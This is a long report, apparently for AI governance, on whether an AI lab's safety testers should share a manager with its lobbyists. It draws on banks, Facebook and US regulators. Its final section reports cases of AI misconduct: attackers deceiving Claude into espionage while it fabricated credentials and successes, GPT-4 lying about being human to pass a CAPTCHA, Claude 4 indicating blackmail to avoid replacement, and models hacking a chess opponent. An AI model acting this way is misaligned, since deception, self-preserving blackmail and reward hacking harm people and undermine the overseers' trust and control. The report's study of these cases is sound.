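At large US companies, the chief lawyer traditionally oversaw compliance and sometimes ran it personally, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Chief Compliance Officer*. Burke's *Why Compliance and Legal Still Need to Break Up* describes how legal leaders have mostly wanted to keep this arrangement, while compliance specialists have wanted to report directly to the chief executive or the board. Each group tends to favour the arrangement that gives it more authority.

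Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, argued in *Don't Divorce the GC and Compliance Officer* (Corporate Counsel, 2010) that the compliance chief should report to the general counsel and the finance chief. He reasoned that compliance needs experts in many subjects, such as competition, employment and environmental law, and that these experts also advise on new products and deals, so they have to work for the general counsel or the finance chief. In his view, a separate compliance department would need a second set of experts, and the two departments would fight over responsibilities. He wanted the compliance chief to concentrate on process, including training, risk assessments and a single code of conduct.

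A general counsel who depends on the chief executive for pay and promotion may not be candid. Heineman replied to this objection that culture matters more than structure, because the chief executive of a good company wants honest advice and an independent compliance chief would be ignored in a bad company anyway. But he would also let the compliance chief go to the board at any time, including about misconduct by the general counsel, which is a considerable concession that the normal reporting line can fail.

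In 2023, the inspector general of the US health department advised health care organisations that a compliance officer should report to the chief executive or the board, and should neither lead nor report to the legal or finance department, according to Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023). McDermott's *New Board Compliance Guidance Prompts General Counsel Focus* points out that no law forbids a compliance officer from reporting to the general counsel. But regulators have sometimes imposed the separation on individual companies. A settlement with Pfizer required its compliance chief to report to the chief executive rather than the general counsel.

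The case for separation rests on the difference between a lawyer's job and a compliance officer's. A lawyer defends the company and may want to describe a breach as narrowly as the facts allow, while a compliance officer has to find out how far it spread. A general counsel who also manages lobbying, and has been telling legislators that the company follows its own rules, has a further reason to prefer the narrow description.

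Heineman's point about expertise is much weaker for AI testers than for lawyers. A competition lawyer uses the same knowledge to approve a merger and to investigate a cartel. Testing and lobbying have much less in common, so a company could separate its testers without hiring more.

### Did banks with stronger risk functions lose less?

Banks made similar bets on American mortgages before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, but some lost far more than others. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined whether the strength of banks' risk functions helps explain the difference. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

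They used annual reports and other filings to build an index for each bank, covering 1994 to 2009. It combines the importance of the risk function within the bank with the quality of the board's risk oversight. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) describes an early version with five components, including whether the chief risk officer sat on the executive board. The index therefore mixes an officer's independence with rank and power.

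Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which is 12 or 13 days. During the crisis, banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, a smaller share of bad loans, a higher return on assets and better share returns. Aebi and colleagues report that in the 2010 version of the research, which covered 74 banks, those with a high index in 2006 also had less exposure to risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets.

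Strong risk functions did not seem to make banks less profitable. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next. However, banks with a high index had better share returns than the rest only during the crisis, so in other years a chief executive watching the share price would have had little reason to strengthen the risk function.

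Aebi and colleagues looked more directly at reporting lines. They collected data on the governance of 372 US banks in 2006 and followed the banks' performance from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher share returns and returns on equity than other banks, though in this period higher returns often meant smaller losses. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others.

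This result is the most relevant to who should manage safety enforcers, and it suggests that access to the board matters. But only 49 of the 372 banks had a chief risk officer on the executive board, and most banks before the crisis had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief. The comparison of reporting lines therefore probably depends on far fewer than 372 banks. Most of the other risk governance measures that Aebi and colleagues tested, such as having a separate risk committee, had no significant relationship with performance.

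A risk officer also needs a board that wants caution. Aebi and colleagues cite a study of 296 financial firms in 30 countries in which firms with more independent boards had worse share returns in the crisis. In a separate study of 98 banks, those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse. One explanation is that these boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A chief risk officer who reported directly to such a board might have found little support, and the same could happen to a safety enforcer at an AI lab whose directors want faster releases.

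In a third study, from 2009, Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig examined subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. They measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives. According to Ellul and Yerramilli's summary, lenders with relatively powerful risk managers had lower default rates on the mortgages they made. High pay for a risk manager probably reflects influence more than it creates it. Still, employees will notice if a company says that safety comes first but pays its chief safety officer much less than its chief lobbyist.

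### Cautious banks may choose strong officers

All three studies compare banks that chose their own arrangements. A cautious bank may both make safer loans and hire a powerful risk officer, even if the officer doesn't make the loans safer. For example, half of all banks might be cautious and lose 2% in a crisis, while the other half are bold and lose 6%, whatever their risk officers do. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the bold ones have strong officers, then banks with strong officers lose 2.8% on average and the others lose 5.2%. Strong officers would appear to cut losses almost in half, even though they have no effect in this example.

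The bias can also make strong risk officers look less useful than they are, because a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer to manage them. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this: the index was higher at banks with less capital, more derivatives trading, and pay that rewarded the chief executive when the share price became more volatile.

To see which pattern was more common, they looked at how banks reacted to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. A bank that chose its controls to fit its risks should have strengthened those controls after large losses. But banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next eleven years, and did not strengthen them any faster. This suggests that bold banks tended to stay bold and keep weak controls, as in the example above.

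Ellul and Yerramilli reduced the problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years. A culture that never changes cannot explain why the same bank has lower tail risk after strengthening its risk function, but a change in culture could. After a bad year, for example, a bank might decide to be more careful, and then both cut its risks and promote its risk officer. They acknowledge that this is very hard to rule out. They ran further statistical tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole relationship, though they may still explain part of it.

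Aebi and colleagues measured governance before the crisis began, so the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines they recorded. But a board that asked to hear directly from its risk officer in 2006 may already have been more worried than other boards. In none of these studies were reporting lines assigned at random or nearly so.

### What later research found

Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that a strong risk function can restrain tail risk if it fits the bank's business model and culture. *Risk governance*, a later study, examined US bank holding companies that, after regulators intervened, adopted formal practices for deciding at board level how much risk to take. These banks' performance improved significantly, and the practices were associated with their tail risk. Regulatory pressure makes it less likely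 that only naturally cautious banks adopted the practices, but some banks may have complied more willingly than others.

Sociologists have been more sceptical. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin argued in 2017 that appointing chief risk officers had encouraged large US banks to use more new, risky derivatives. They suggested that many of these officers saw their job as increasing returns for shareholders, and so approved of the new products. They also suggested that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk.

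This finding appears to conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli's because the two studies measured different things. A bank can appoint a chief risk officer, as many did around 2000, without giving the officer much power. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the officer had. Together, the studies suggest that appointing a risk officer without authority may be worse than having none, since it can make everyone else feel less responsible. An AI company might run the same risk if its engineers assume that a safety team will catch whatever they miss, but that team has lost access to them.

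### HBOS and Paul Moore

HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001, grew quickly, needed a government rescue in 2008, and became part of Lloyds in January 2009. Paul Moore had run its group regulatory risk department until the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him. In February 2009, Moore told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the bank's leaders that it was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. Moore said his successor had come from sales and had never worked as a risk manager.

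HBOS denied that it had dismissed Moore for raising concerns. It had commissioned the accounting firm KPMG to investigate his allegations, and KPMG had sided with the bank. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor. Crosby also denied the allegations, but resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator the day after Moore's evidence became public.

In its 2013 report on the bank's failure, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that the group risk function had lower status than the divisions that made the loans. The function's leaders lacked experience in risk management and knew that their next promotion would probably be to a job elsewhere in the bank. The Commission blamed the function's design, held Crosby responsible for it, and criticised his successor, Andy Hornby, for failing to fix it.

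HBOS had a risk function, but it had little independence. The chief executive could remove a senior risk manager, and the risk function's leaders depended for their careers on the colleagues they were supposed to challenge. Under the Basel Committee's current draft, the board would have to approve the removal of a chief risk officer, and the bank would have to announce it. Moore was not the chief risk officer, so this rule might not have protected him. An AI company that copied the rule would need to decide how far down the hierarchy it should apply.

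Keeping Moore might not have saved the bank. He managed regulatory risk, and much of what he challenged concerned sales to ordinary customers. The largest losses came from corporate lending, where HBOS wrote off about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011, roughly a fifth of the division's loans at the end of 2008. The bank made many of its worst decisions after he left.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

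Credit Suisse had a much more complete set of controls when it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client in 2021. The client, Archegos Capital Management, invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang and had used borrowed money to make very large bets on a few companies' shares. It made these bets through swaps, contracts in which the bank paid Archegos any gains on the shares and Archegos paid the bank any losses. Archegos also had to deposit money, called margin, in case it could not pay. It defaulted when several of the shares fell that March.

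The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board, which published the firm's report in July 2021. The investigators found that the bank's systems had detected the danger. In 2020, the bank's estimate of its potential loss on Archegos rose to more than ten times its limit. Staff discussed the problem for months, and a committee that reviewed risky clients considered it, but the bank let Archegos keep trading with low margins. In March 2021, while Archegos was putting off calls about stricter terms, the bank paid it $2.4 billion as Archegos's positions gained value.

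Credit Suisse had a chief risk officer on its executive board and a credit risk department outside the trading business. But staff did not tell top executives how large the bank's exposure to Archegos was until the final days. The report describes an unwillingness to have difficult conversations and a loss of experienced people from the risk department. The trading business also had its own risk managers, whose head had previously worked in sales and dealt with Archegos as a client. Credit Suisse earned only about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, a small return for the risk.

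The people here who had formal independence did not use it firmly enough. Heineman could cite the case as evidence that culture matters more than structure. But a rule that automatically stopped new trades once the limit was exceeded by a certain amount might still have helped, because nobody would have needed the courage to object. Google's alert thresholds are not automatic stops, since staff still judge whether to go ahead.

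### Banks that lobby

A 2012 study by Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel compared mortgage lenders that lobbied on lending rules with lenders that did not. From 2000 to 2007, lenders that lobbied more intensively made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded their lending faster, and more quickly increased the share of their loans that they sold. In 2008, late payments were more common in the areas where these lenders had grown fastest. These lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

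In 2019, Thomas Lambert found that US bank supervisors were about 45% less likely to begin an enforcement action against a bank that lobbied than against one that did not. The lobbying banks were also riskier and performed worse. This fits regulatory capture, in which enforcement serves the industry at the public's expense, better than the innocent explanation that lobbying gives supervisors useful information and well-run banks are better at providing it.

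Reverse causation is a problem here too, because a lender that plans to take more risk has more to gain from lenient rules. Lambert tried to correct for this statistically, but lobbying was not randomly assigned in either study.

If lobbying does make punishment less likely, it also weakens compliance officers inside the bank. One of their best arguments for stopping a deal is that a regulator will punish the bank for it. Executives who believe that their lobbyists can prevent this have less reason to listen. Putting compliance and lobbying under different managers would not solve the problem, because the executives would still know that the lobbying works.

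None of these studies compares banks where compliance officers and lobbyists share a manager to banks where they don't. Igan et al. and Lambert studied whether a bank lobbied, not who managed the lobbying. The research on risk officers measured their power, pay or access to the board, but not what else their managers were responsible for. Researchers could fill this gap by recording which banks' general counsels oversaw both compliance and lobbying, and checking whether those banks broke more rules or took longer to report breaches. For now, the banking evidence supports giving enforcers seniority and direct access to the board more than it supports separating them from lobbyists.

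## What happened at Facebook and in government agencies that combined such roles?

At Facebook, the staff who wrote the rules on what users could post and handled the hardest cases reported to the executive in charge of government relations, as did the lobbyists. Because the people who restrained the business shared a boss with its lobbyists, Facebook is a closer precedent for an AI lab than any bank. Three US agencies had a similar mix of duties, since each policed an industry that it was also supposed to promote or raise money from.

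### One policy department at Facebook

Monika Bickert, a former federal prosecutor, joined Facebook in 2012 and came to oversee both writing and enforcing its content rules, according to *Meta's longtime content policy chief Bickert leaving to teach at Harvard* (Horwitz, 2026). She reported to Joel Kaplan, a former White House official who became head of global public policy in 2014. Thousands of moderators in a separate operations department handled ordinary posts. The policy department mattered mostly when a rule was unclear or an important person had broken it.

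Brian Fishman's job shows how close the two kinds of work were. He set Facebook's rules on terrorist and hate groups and reported mainly to Bickert, but his formal title was director of public policy. He told the House January 6th Committee that he sometimes went with public policy colleagues to talk to members of Congress (*Interview of Brian Fishman*, 2022). He described himself as an in-house expert on how terrorist and hate groups operate, so he may have been advising the members rather than lobbying them.

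Facebook involved its policy staff partly because they knew the local language and politics and could warn colleagues about the legal risks of a decision. Governments can also block a social network, so a company that ignored them might lose all its users in a country over a single post. Critics inside Facebook replied that an independent team could provide the translation and local knowledge, and that obeying a country's laws does not require pleasing its politicians.

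### The dispute over hate speech in India

On 14 August 2020, The Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's head of public policy in India, had opposed applying the hate-speech rules to T. Raja Singh, a lawmaker from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Singh had called Muslims traitors, according to Dawn's *Facebook employees internally question policy after India content controversy* (2020). Das advised against punishing BJP members because it could damage "the company's business prospects in the country", according to the Journal's report, quoted in Chowdhury's *WSJ Exposé On Facebook & BJP Triggers Political Row In India* (2020). Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook employees had already flagged posts by Singh and three other Hindu nationalists as breaking the rules, but the company deleted the posts only after the Journal asked about them.

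Employees were considering whether to designate Singh a "dangerous individual" under the kind of rule that Fishman's team managed. Under such a rule, Facebook bans a person or group from the platform instead of judging each post. Fishman called this a blunt instrument but said it lets the company act before the next harmful post appears. Banning a ruling-party lawmaker would probably have angered the government much more than deleting one of his posts.

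Facebook disputed part of the story. Its spokesman acknowledged that Das had raised concerns about the political fallout, but said her opposition was not the only reason Singh had stayed on the platform. In 2021, the head of Facebook India, Ajit Mohan, rejected reports that a top executive had vetoed action against Singh, according to Scroll.in's *Facebook India head rejects report of executive not taking action* (2021). Even if both statements are true, the spokesman conceded that a lobbyist's worry about the government was part of the discussion of whether someone had broken a safety rule.

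Facebook banned Singh that September. Das left in October, and WhatsApp's public policy director, Shivnath Thukral, was asked to take over her duties, according to *Ankhi Das Leaves Facebook India After Hate Speech Dispute* (Perrigo, 2020). Facebook had replaced Das but kept content policy and government relations under one executive.

### What employees wrote in 2020

The Indian case was one of several that employees collected. In September 2020, one employee called for a "firewall" around the moderation teams and wrote that some directors wanted to formally exclude political considerations from decisions about posts, according to The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*. The fullest account is *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal memo that a departing employee wrote that December. It argues that public policy and communications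 staff regularly gave input on enforcement, new rules and algorithm design, and often blocked changes that could hurt powerful politicians.

The examples vary in strength. In July 2020, someone vetoed changes to how Facebook recommended groups, writing that some publishers would lose traffic and might accuse Facebook of political bias shortly before the US election. This written objection is good evidence of political influence.

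In early 2020, Facebook's public policy staff also challenged several penalties that pages had received for repeatedly sharing misinformation, mostly on behalf of large conservative publishers such as Breitbart and PragerU. The company overturned many of these penalties. One employee warned that a publisher was "extremely sensitive" and had publicly claimed bias before. However, the policy staff may have been right in some of these cases, because fact-checkers can make mistakes.

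A 2019 dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is responding to a fair complaint or to political pressure. An anti-abortion group, Live Action, posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary, and a fact-checking organisation rated the claim false. After Republican senators complained, Facebook exempted the video from fact-checking under a draft policy it never formally adopted. It also complained to the fact-checkers' professional network that the reviewers had ties to advocacy groups. The network upheld the rating but agreed that the reviewers should have disclosed those ties. The senators' side therefore had a legitimate complaint about the process, but Facebook also made up an exception for them.

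The author quoted several colleagues who blamed the reporting line. An engineering lead on election safety wrote that Facebook forced its policy staff to pursue two goals at once, clear rules and good relations with governments. Another employee had heard from many people in content policy who felt pressure to match their recommendations to politicians' interests and blamed the two teams' shared management. Facebook's former chief security officer, Alex Stamos, had argued publicly that each goal needed its own vice-president. He added that outside the United States, Facebook tended to hire its local policy heads from the ruling party.

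Colleagues who read the memo raised objections. One was torn because following its advice might provoke governments to tax, ban or break up the company, which would end the good Facebook did. Another thought the author contradicted himself by wanting executives to intervene less but the company to remove more. The author admitted the argument was not fully coherent. The memo is also a critic's selection of cases, and nobody counted how often policy staff gave advice that made a decision more accurate.

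US senators later asked about the same penalties, including whether Facebook ever considered political repercussions when applying them. Meta (2023), as the company was by then called, replied without saying yes or no that such decisions are "governed by our policies".

### How Twitter and Google compared

Twitter kept a firewall between its moderators and its policy team, and Google's content and public policy teams answered to different managers, according to Business Insider's account of a Politico article from 2021. But a few levels up, one executive at each company oversaw both teams. Vijaya Gadde ran legal affairs, public policy, and trust and safety at Twitter, and Kent Walker oversaw content and public policy at Google.

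In May 2020, President Trump posted on both Twitter and Facebook about shooting looters. Twitter hid the post behind a warning that it glorified violence, and Facebook left it up. Twitter's structure may have made its decision easier, but the companies also had different rules and different chief executives. Mark Zuckerberg had long been reluctant to restrict politicians' speech, and he made Facebook's decision personally. Separating enforcement from lobbying does little when the chief executive takes over the case.

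### The Oversight Board's opinion on cross-check

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, about cross-check, a programme that gave some prominent users extra protection from Facebook's rules. Facebook, now Meta, asked its Oversight Board to review the programme. Meta funds the board, which is made up of outside experts, and has to follow its rulings on individual posts but not its general advice. The board published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* in December 2022.

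Meta was then making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) presents cross-check as a way to prevent some of them. For most people, Meta acted on a post once a moderator or automated system had decided that it broke the rules. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while others reviewed it:

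1. A regional team with local knowledge looked at the post first.
2. If that team agreed that the post broke the rules, a more specialised team reviewed it. This team could make exceptions, for example because the post was newsworthy.
3. In difficult cases, the specialists consulted content experts and the local public policy, communications and legal staff.
4. Senior leaders could make the final decision if the consequences for the company were serious.

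The process ended as soon as any reviewer found the post acceptable, which favoured leaving posts up even if every reviewer was honest. If each of the four stages had an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a post that broke the rules, the post would have a 59% chance of staying up. Lobbyists entered at the third stage, where they could add to this tendency.

The reviews were also slow. Decisions took more than five days on average and about 12 days for posts from the United States, and one post waited 222 days. Meta told the board that posts get most of their views when they are new. In one case, the footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of someone without their consent, and people viewed it 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta would normally have disabled the account, but it only deleted the content.

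The extra reviews corrected many mistakes. Depending on the period, reviewers decided that between 30% and 90% of the listed users' posts had not broken the rules. But the board found no sign that Meta checked whether these final decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so nobody could tell how many reversals corrected an error and how many favoured an important user. An AI company that let its lobbyists comment on test results would face the same problem unless it had outsiders recheck a sample.

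The board concluded that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Two of its 32 recommendations concerned lobbyists. First, the team that reviews posts important for human rights should not report to public policy or government relations staff. Second, specialised staff should decide who goes on the protected lists, and public policy teams should only be able to nominate users, because their lobbying of governments creates "unavoidable conflicting incentives".

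### What Meta accepted

Meta agreed to partly implement both recommendations. It said its Global Operations department, which has a different reporting line from public policy, already managed the lists. That department decided who qualified in three of the six categories, and the legal and partnerships teams decided the other three. The partnerships team's role left a different conflict of interest in place, because the board had also warned against involving people who manage relationships with the users concerned.

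Meta refused to exclude lobbyists from decisions about posts. Reviewers would still consult its public policy staff along with other groups, and Meta said no single team's views determined the outcome. It added that all its teams "ultimately ladder up to the same leadership". That is true of any company, so the argument would count against separating any two departments. Meta itself cited separate reporting lines to defend how it managed the lists.

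Meta's commitment later weakened. By the second half of 2024, the company had changed the status of the recommendation on lists from "Implementing in Part" to "Assessing Feasibility". In March 2025, it asked the board how to extend cross-check to more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

In January 2025, Kaplan, by then chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", shortly before President Trump took office, according to BusinessWorld's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. Zuckerberg supported the changes, so a separate content department might not have prevented them, but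 it would have had its own senior executive to argue with Kaplan.

In March 2026, Bickert announced that she was leaving for Harvard Law School. Horwitz reported that she would stay until August and plan the handover with Kevin Martin, who oversees Meta's global policy team. This suggests that content policy was still in the same part of the company as government relations more than five years after the dispute in India.

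Facebook's experience probably overstates, in some respects, the danger of combining these roles at an AI company. Facebook's enforcers had to judge the politicians its lobbyists needed to please, while an AI company's testers judge models. Facebook's decisions were also small and numerous, so a favour could go unnoticed. An AI company releases only a few major models a year, and each release leaves a longer record. But one bad decision about a model could do far more harm than one about a post.

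### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 US law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to make sure it was safe. The AEC first tried separating the two jobs internally. In 1961, it gave its regulatory staff their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners.

This did not make the regulators independent, because they still relied on the other side of the agency for evidence. The division that developed new reactors also controlled most of the money for safety research, and its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new type of reactor. In 1972, the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop a reactor from melting if it loses its normal coolant. Experts from the agency's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety standards. The AEC moved safety research out of Shaw's division in 1973.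 Structural separation therefore has to cover budgets as well as managers.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Supporters of the law argued that one agency could not credibly promote nuclear power and regulate it. After the oil embargo of 1973, they also wanted a single government agency for energy research, and the AEC's laboratories were to be a large part of it.

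The results were mixed. In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because their pipes might not survive an earthquake, which showed that it was willing to impose large costs on the industry. Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. It also found signs that the AEC's enthusiasm for nuclear power still influenced the NRC, which had inherited many of the AEC's employees. Larocque found something similar at the banks in the Global Settlement, where the remaining bias came from analysts hired before the reform.

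Later critics have accused the NRC of the opposite fault. They argue that it demands more safety than is worthwhile because it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity. Congress partly agreed in 2024, when it told the agency to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A separate safety team at an AI company might become too cautious for the same reason.

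### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was also responsible for both promoting its industry and keeping it safe. In May 1996, a plane belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing budget airline, caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The transport secretary, Federico Peña, quickly assured the public that the airline was safe. It then emerged that FAA staff had suggested months earlier that the agency reconsider ValuJet's certification. The FAA grounded the airline in June, and Peña asked Congress to make safety the agency's main mission.

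Accident investigators found that the FAA had not properly supervised ValuJet's maintenance contractors. They also found that it had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in cargo holds like the one where the fire began, although they had recommended both years before. Reluctance to burden airlines could explain both failures, but a shortage of inspectors could also explain the poor supervision.

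Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation that October, but changed little else. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they did not mean to alter the agency's organisation or functions, and were mainly responding to public perceptions of a conflict. No staff had to move, and no manager lost a responsibility. The law still listed the development of civil aviation among the things the FAA should consider.

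Unsurprisingly, similar problems returned. In 2008, two FAA inspectors told Congress that their supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly planes that had missed mandatory checks for cracks. The transport department's inspector general blamed an overly close relationship between the airline and the FAA office that supervised it. At the time, the FAA had a programme that encouraged staff to treat airlines as customers.

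Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found in 2020 that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. Boeing employees did much of the safety work, checking designs on the FAA's behalf, and their position was much like that of an AI company's testers. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. Changing the FAA's mission could not fix this, because the pressure came from the company that paid them.

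### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and inspected the drilling rigs. It raised billions of dollars a year, and politicians judged it by that income, which strict enforcement could reduce. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history.

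The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced within a month that he would divide the agency into three. One office took over revenue collection that October. A year later, separate bureaus took over leasing and safety enforcement. This went much further than the FAA's change, because the people who enforced the rules got their own director and budget.

A presidential commission agreed in 2011 that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety regulation, but it did not think this was the only cause. MMS had too little money and too few experts to keep up with deepwater drilling. It had about 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf. Some inspectors had accepted gifts from oil companies, and one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Separating the inspectors from the revenue staff would not have solved any of these problems. The commission also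 wanted more independence than Salazar had provided, including a safety director with a fixed term who would be harder for a new administration to replace.

Enforcement improved slowly. The government introduced stricter drilling rules and hired more inspectors, but it could have done both without the split. Congress's audit office, GAO, found in 2016 that the new safety bureau had made limited progress in improving investigations and enforcement, and still used some procedures from before the spill. In 2019, a new administration relaxed some well-control rules. The leasing and safety bureaus answered to the same secretary, so the split gave little protection against a secretary who wanted more drilling.

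### Why inquiries can mislead

All three reforms followed an accident or a public controversy, which makes it hard to judge how much harm the combined roles had done. Investigators look for causes after a disaster, and they can easily find a conflict of interest in an agency's founding law. Combined agencies that avoid accidents and controversies don't get similar investigations.

If a government had 20 agencies with combined roles and 10 with separate ones, and each had a 10% chance of a disaster regardless of its structure, then on average two combined agencies and one separate agency would have disasters. Inquiries would blame a conflict of interest for two of the three disasters, even though it had caused none of them. The evidence from Facebook has the same bias, because employees leak memos about decisions they consider corrupt, and rarely about a lobbyist who helped a moderator understand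 a local dispute.

The bias can also make a reform look like a failure. Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX drew attention to regulators that Congress had already reformed, but nobody can observe the accidents the reforms may have prevented. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. The FAA supervised those airlines throughout, with a new mission statement and much the same organisation as before. Better aircraft, better training, and a programme in which airlines shared safety data with the agency probably deserve much of the credit. That programme depended on the kind of cooperation between airlines and regulators that had gone too far in the Southwest case.

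## Do lawmakers learn more, or trust less, when safety staff join the advocacy?

A company's safety staff know things about its models that few legislators could find out themselves, such as how an unreleased model performs in tests and how criminals use a released one. The company also wants things from those legislators. By late 2026, members of both US parties were suspicious of AI companies, whether the companies wanted stricter rules or looser ones.

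### What safety staff have told governments

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's threat intelligence team detected a spying campaign that relied on Claude, the company's AI model. The team concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic published its report on 13 November. Thirteen days later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Amodei to testify, in a letter that described the campaign at length. The letter cited only Anthropic's report and one newspaper article.

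Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified that December. The transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), records his estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the espionage attacks. The attackers had deceived the model into treating the attacks as ethical security tests. But Claude made up login details and claimed successes that had not happened, and people still had to approve the most important steps. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded.

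The victims could have noticed the break-ins themselves, but only Anthropic had the records showing how much of the work the model had done. The case mattered to lawmakers because that share suggests a few people can now attack many targets at once. But the committee had no independent way to check Anthropic's estimate.

Graham also asked Congress to expand government testing of models and create better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and he asked the industry to give defenders better tools. He praised several of the Trump administration's AI policies and argued for keeping advanced chips out of China. The requests for testing and intelligence sharing follow fairly directly from the attack. The argument about chips doesn't, because the attackers used an American model. It depends on a prediction that Chinese companies with enough chips could train models that are better at hacking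 than American ones. The prediction may be right, but the investigation didn't test it, and a legislator who heard it from the same scientist in the same five minutes could easily give it the same weight as the findings.

Committee members focused on Anthropic's report during the hearing, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The report was already public, so they could have invited Graham regardless of who managed him. Google also sends technical staff to Congress. Royal Hansen, who runs its security engineering, appeared alongside Graham, and the head of its threat intelligence group testified to the same committee six months later (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Lobbyists can help such witnesses by explaining what a committee wants to know, without being their managers.

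California legislators received company test results mostly in writing. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, a group of experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The evidence that models could help people make weapons grew between the March 2025 draft and the final version in June, partly because developers reported "capability jumps", according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. In one source of this evidence, a system card from that April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, as quoted in the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

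That September, legislators considered SB 53, a bill based on the report's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), their briefing on the bill, described two experiments from company system cards. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off a website, and claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. In the other, Anthropic's researchers told Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The briefing made clear that these were research settings and that experts disagreed about the danger. It also cited outside studies, including one in which models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponent. Legislators would therefore have heard about this kind of behaviour without the companies'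 system cards, but they would have known less about it.

The test results helped explain the danger, while lobbying helped determine how much companies would have to do about it. Anthropic supported SB 53, but several business groups opposed it or asked for amendments. To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

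Safety staff also gave the legislators a model for the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Sixteen companies had promised in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR. Legislators could see from these documents that the requirement was practical. But the law lets each company choose its own thresholds, as the companies already did.

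What officials learn about a model can now affect whether a company may sell it. In 2026, export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. An executive in charge of government relations therefore has more reason to care how testers describe a model.

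### OpenAI's researchers and its lobbyists

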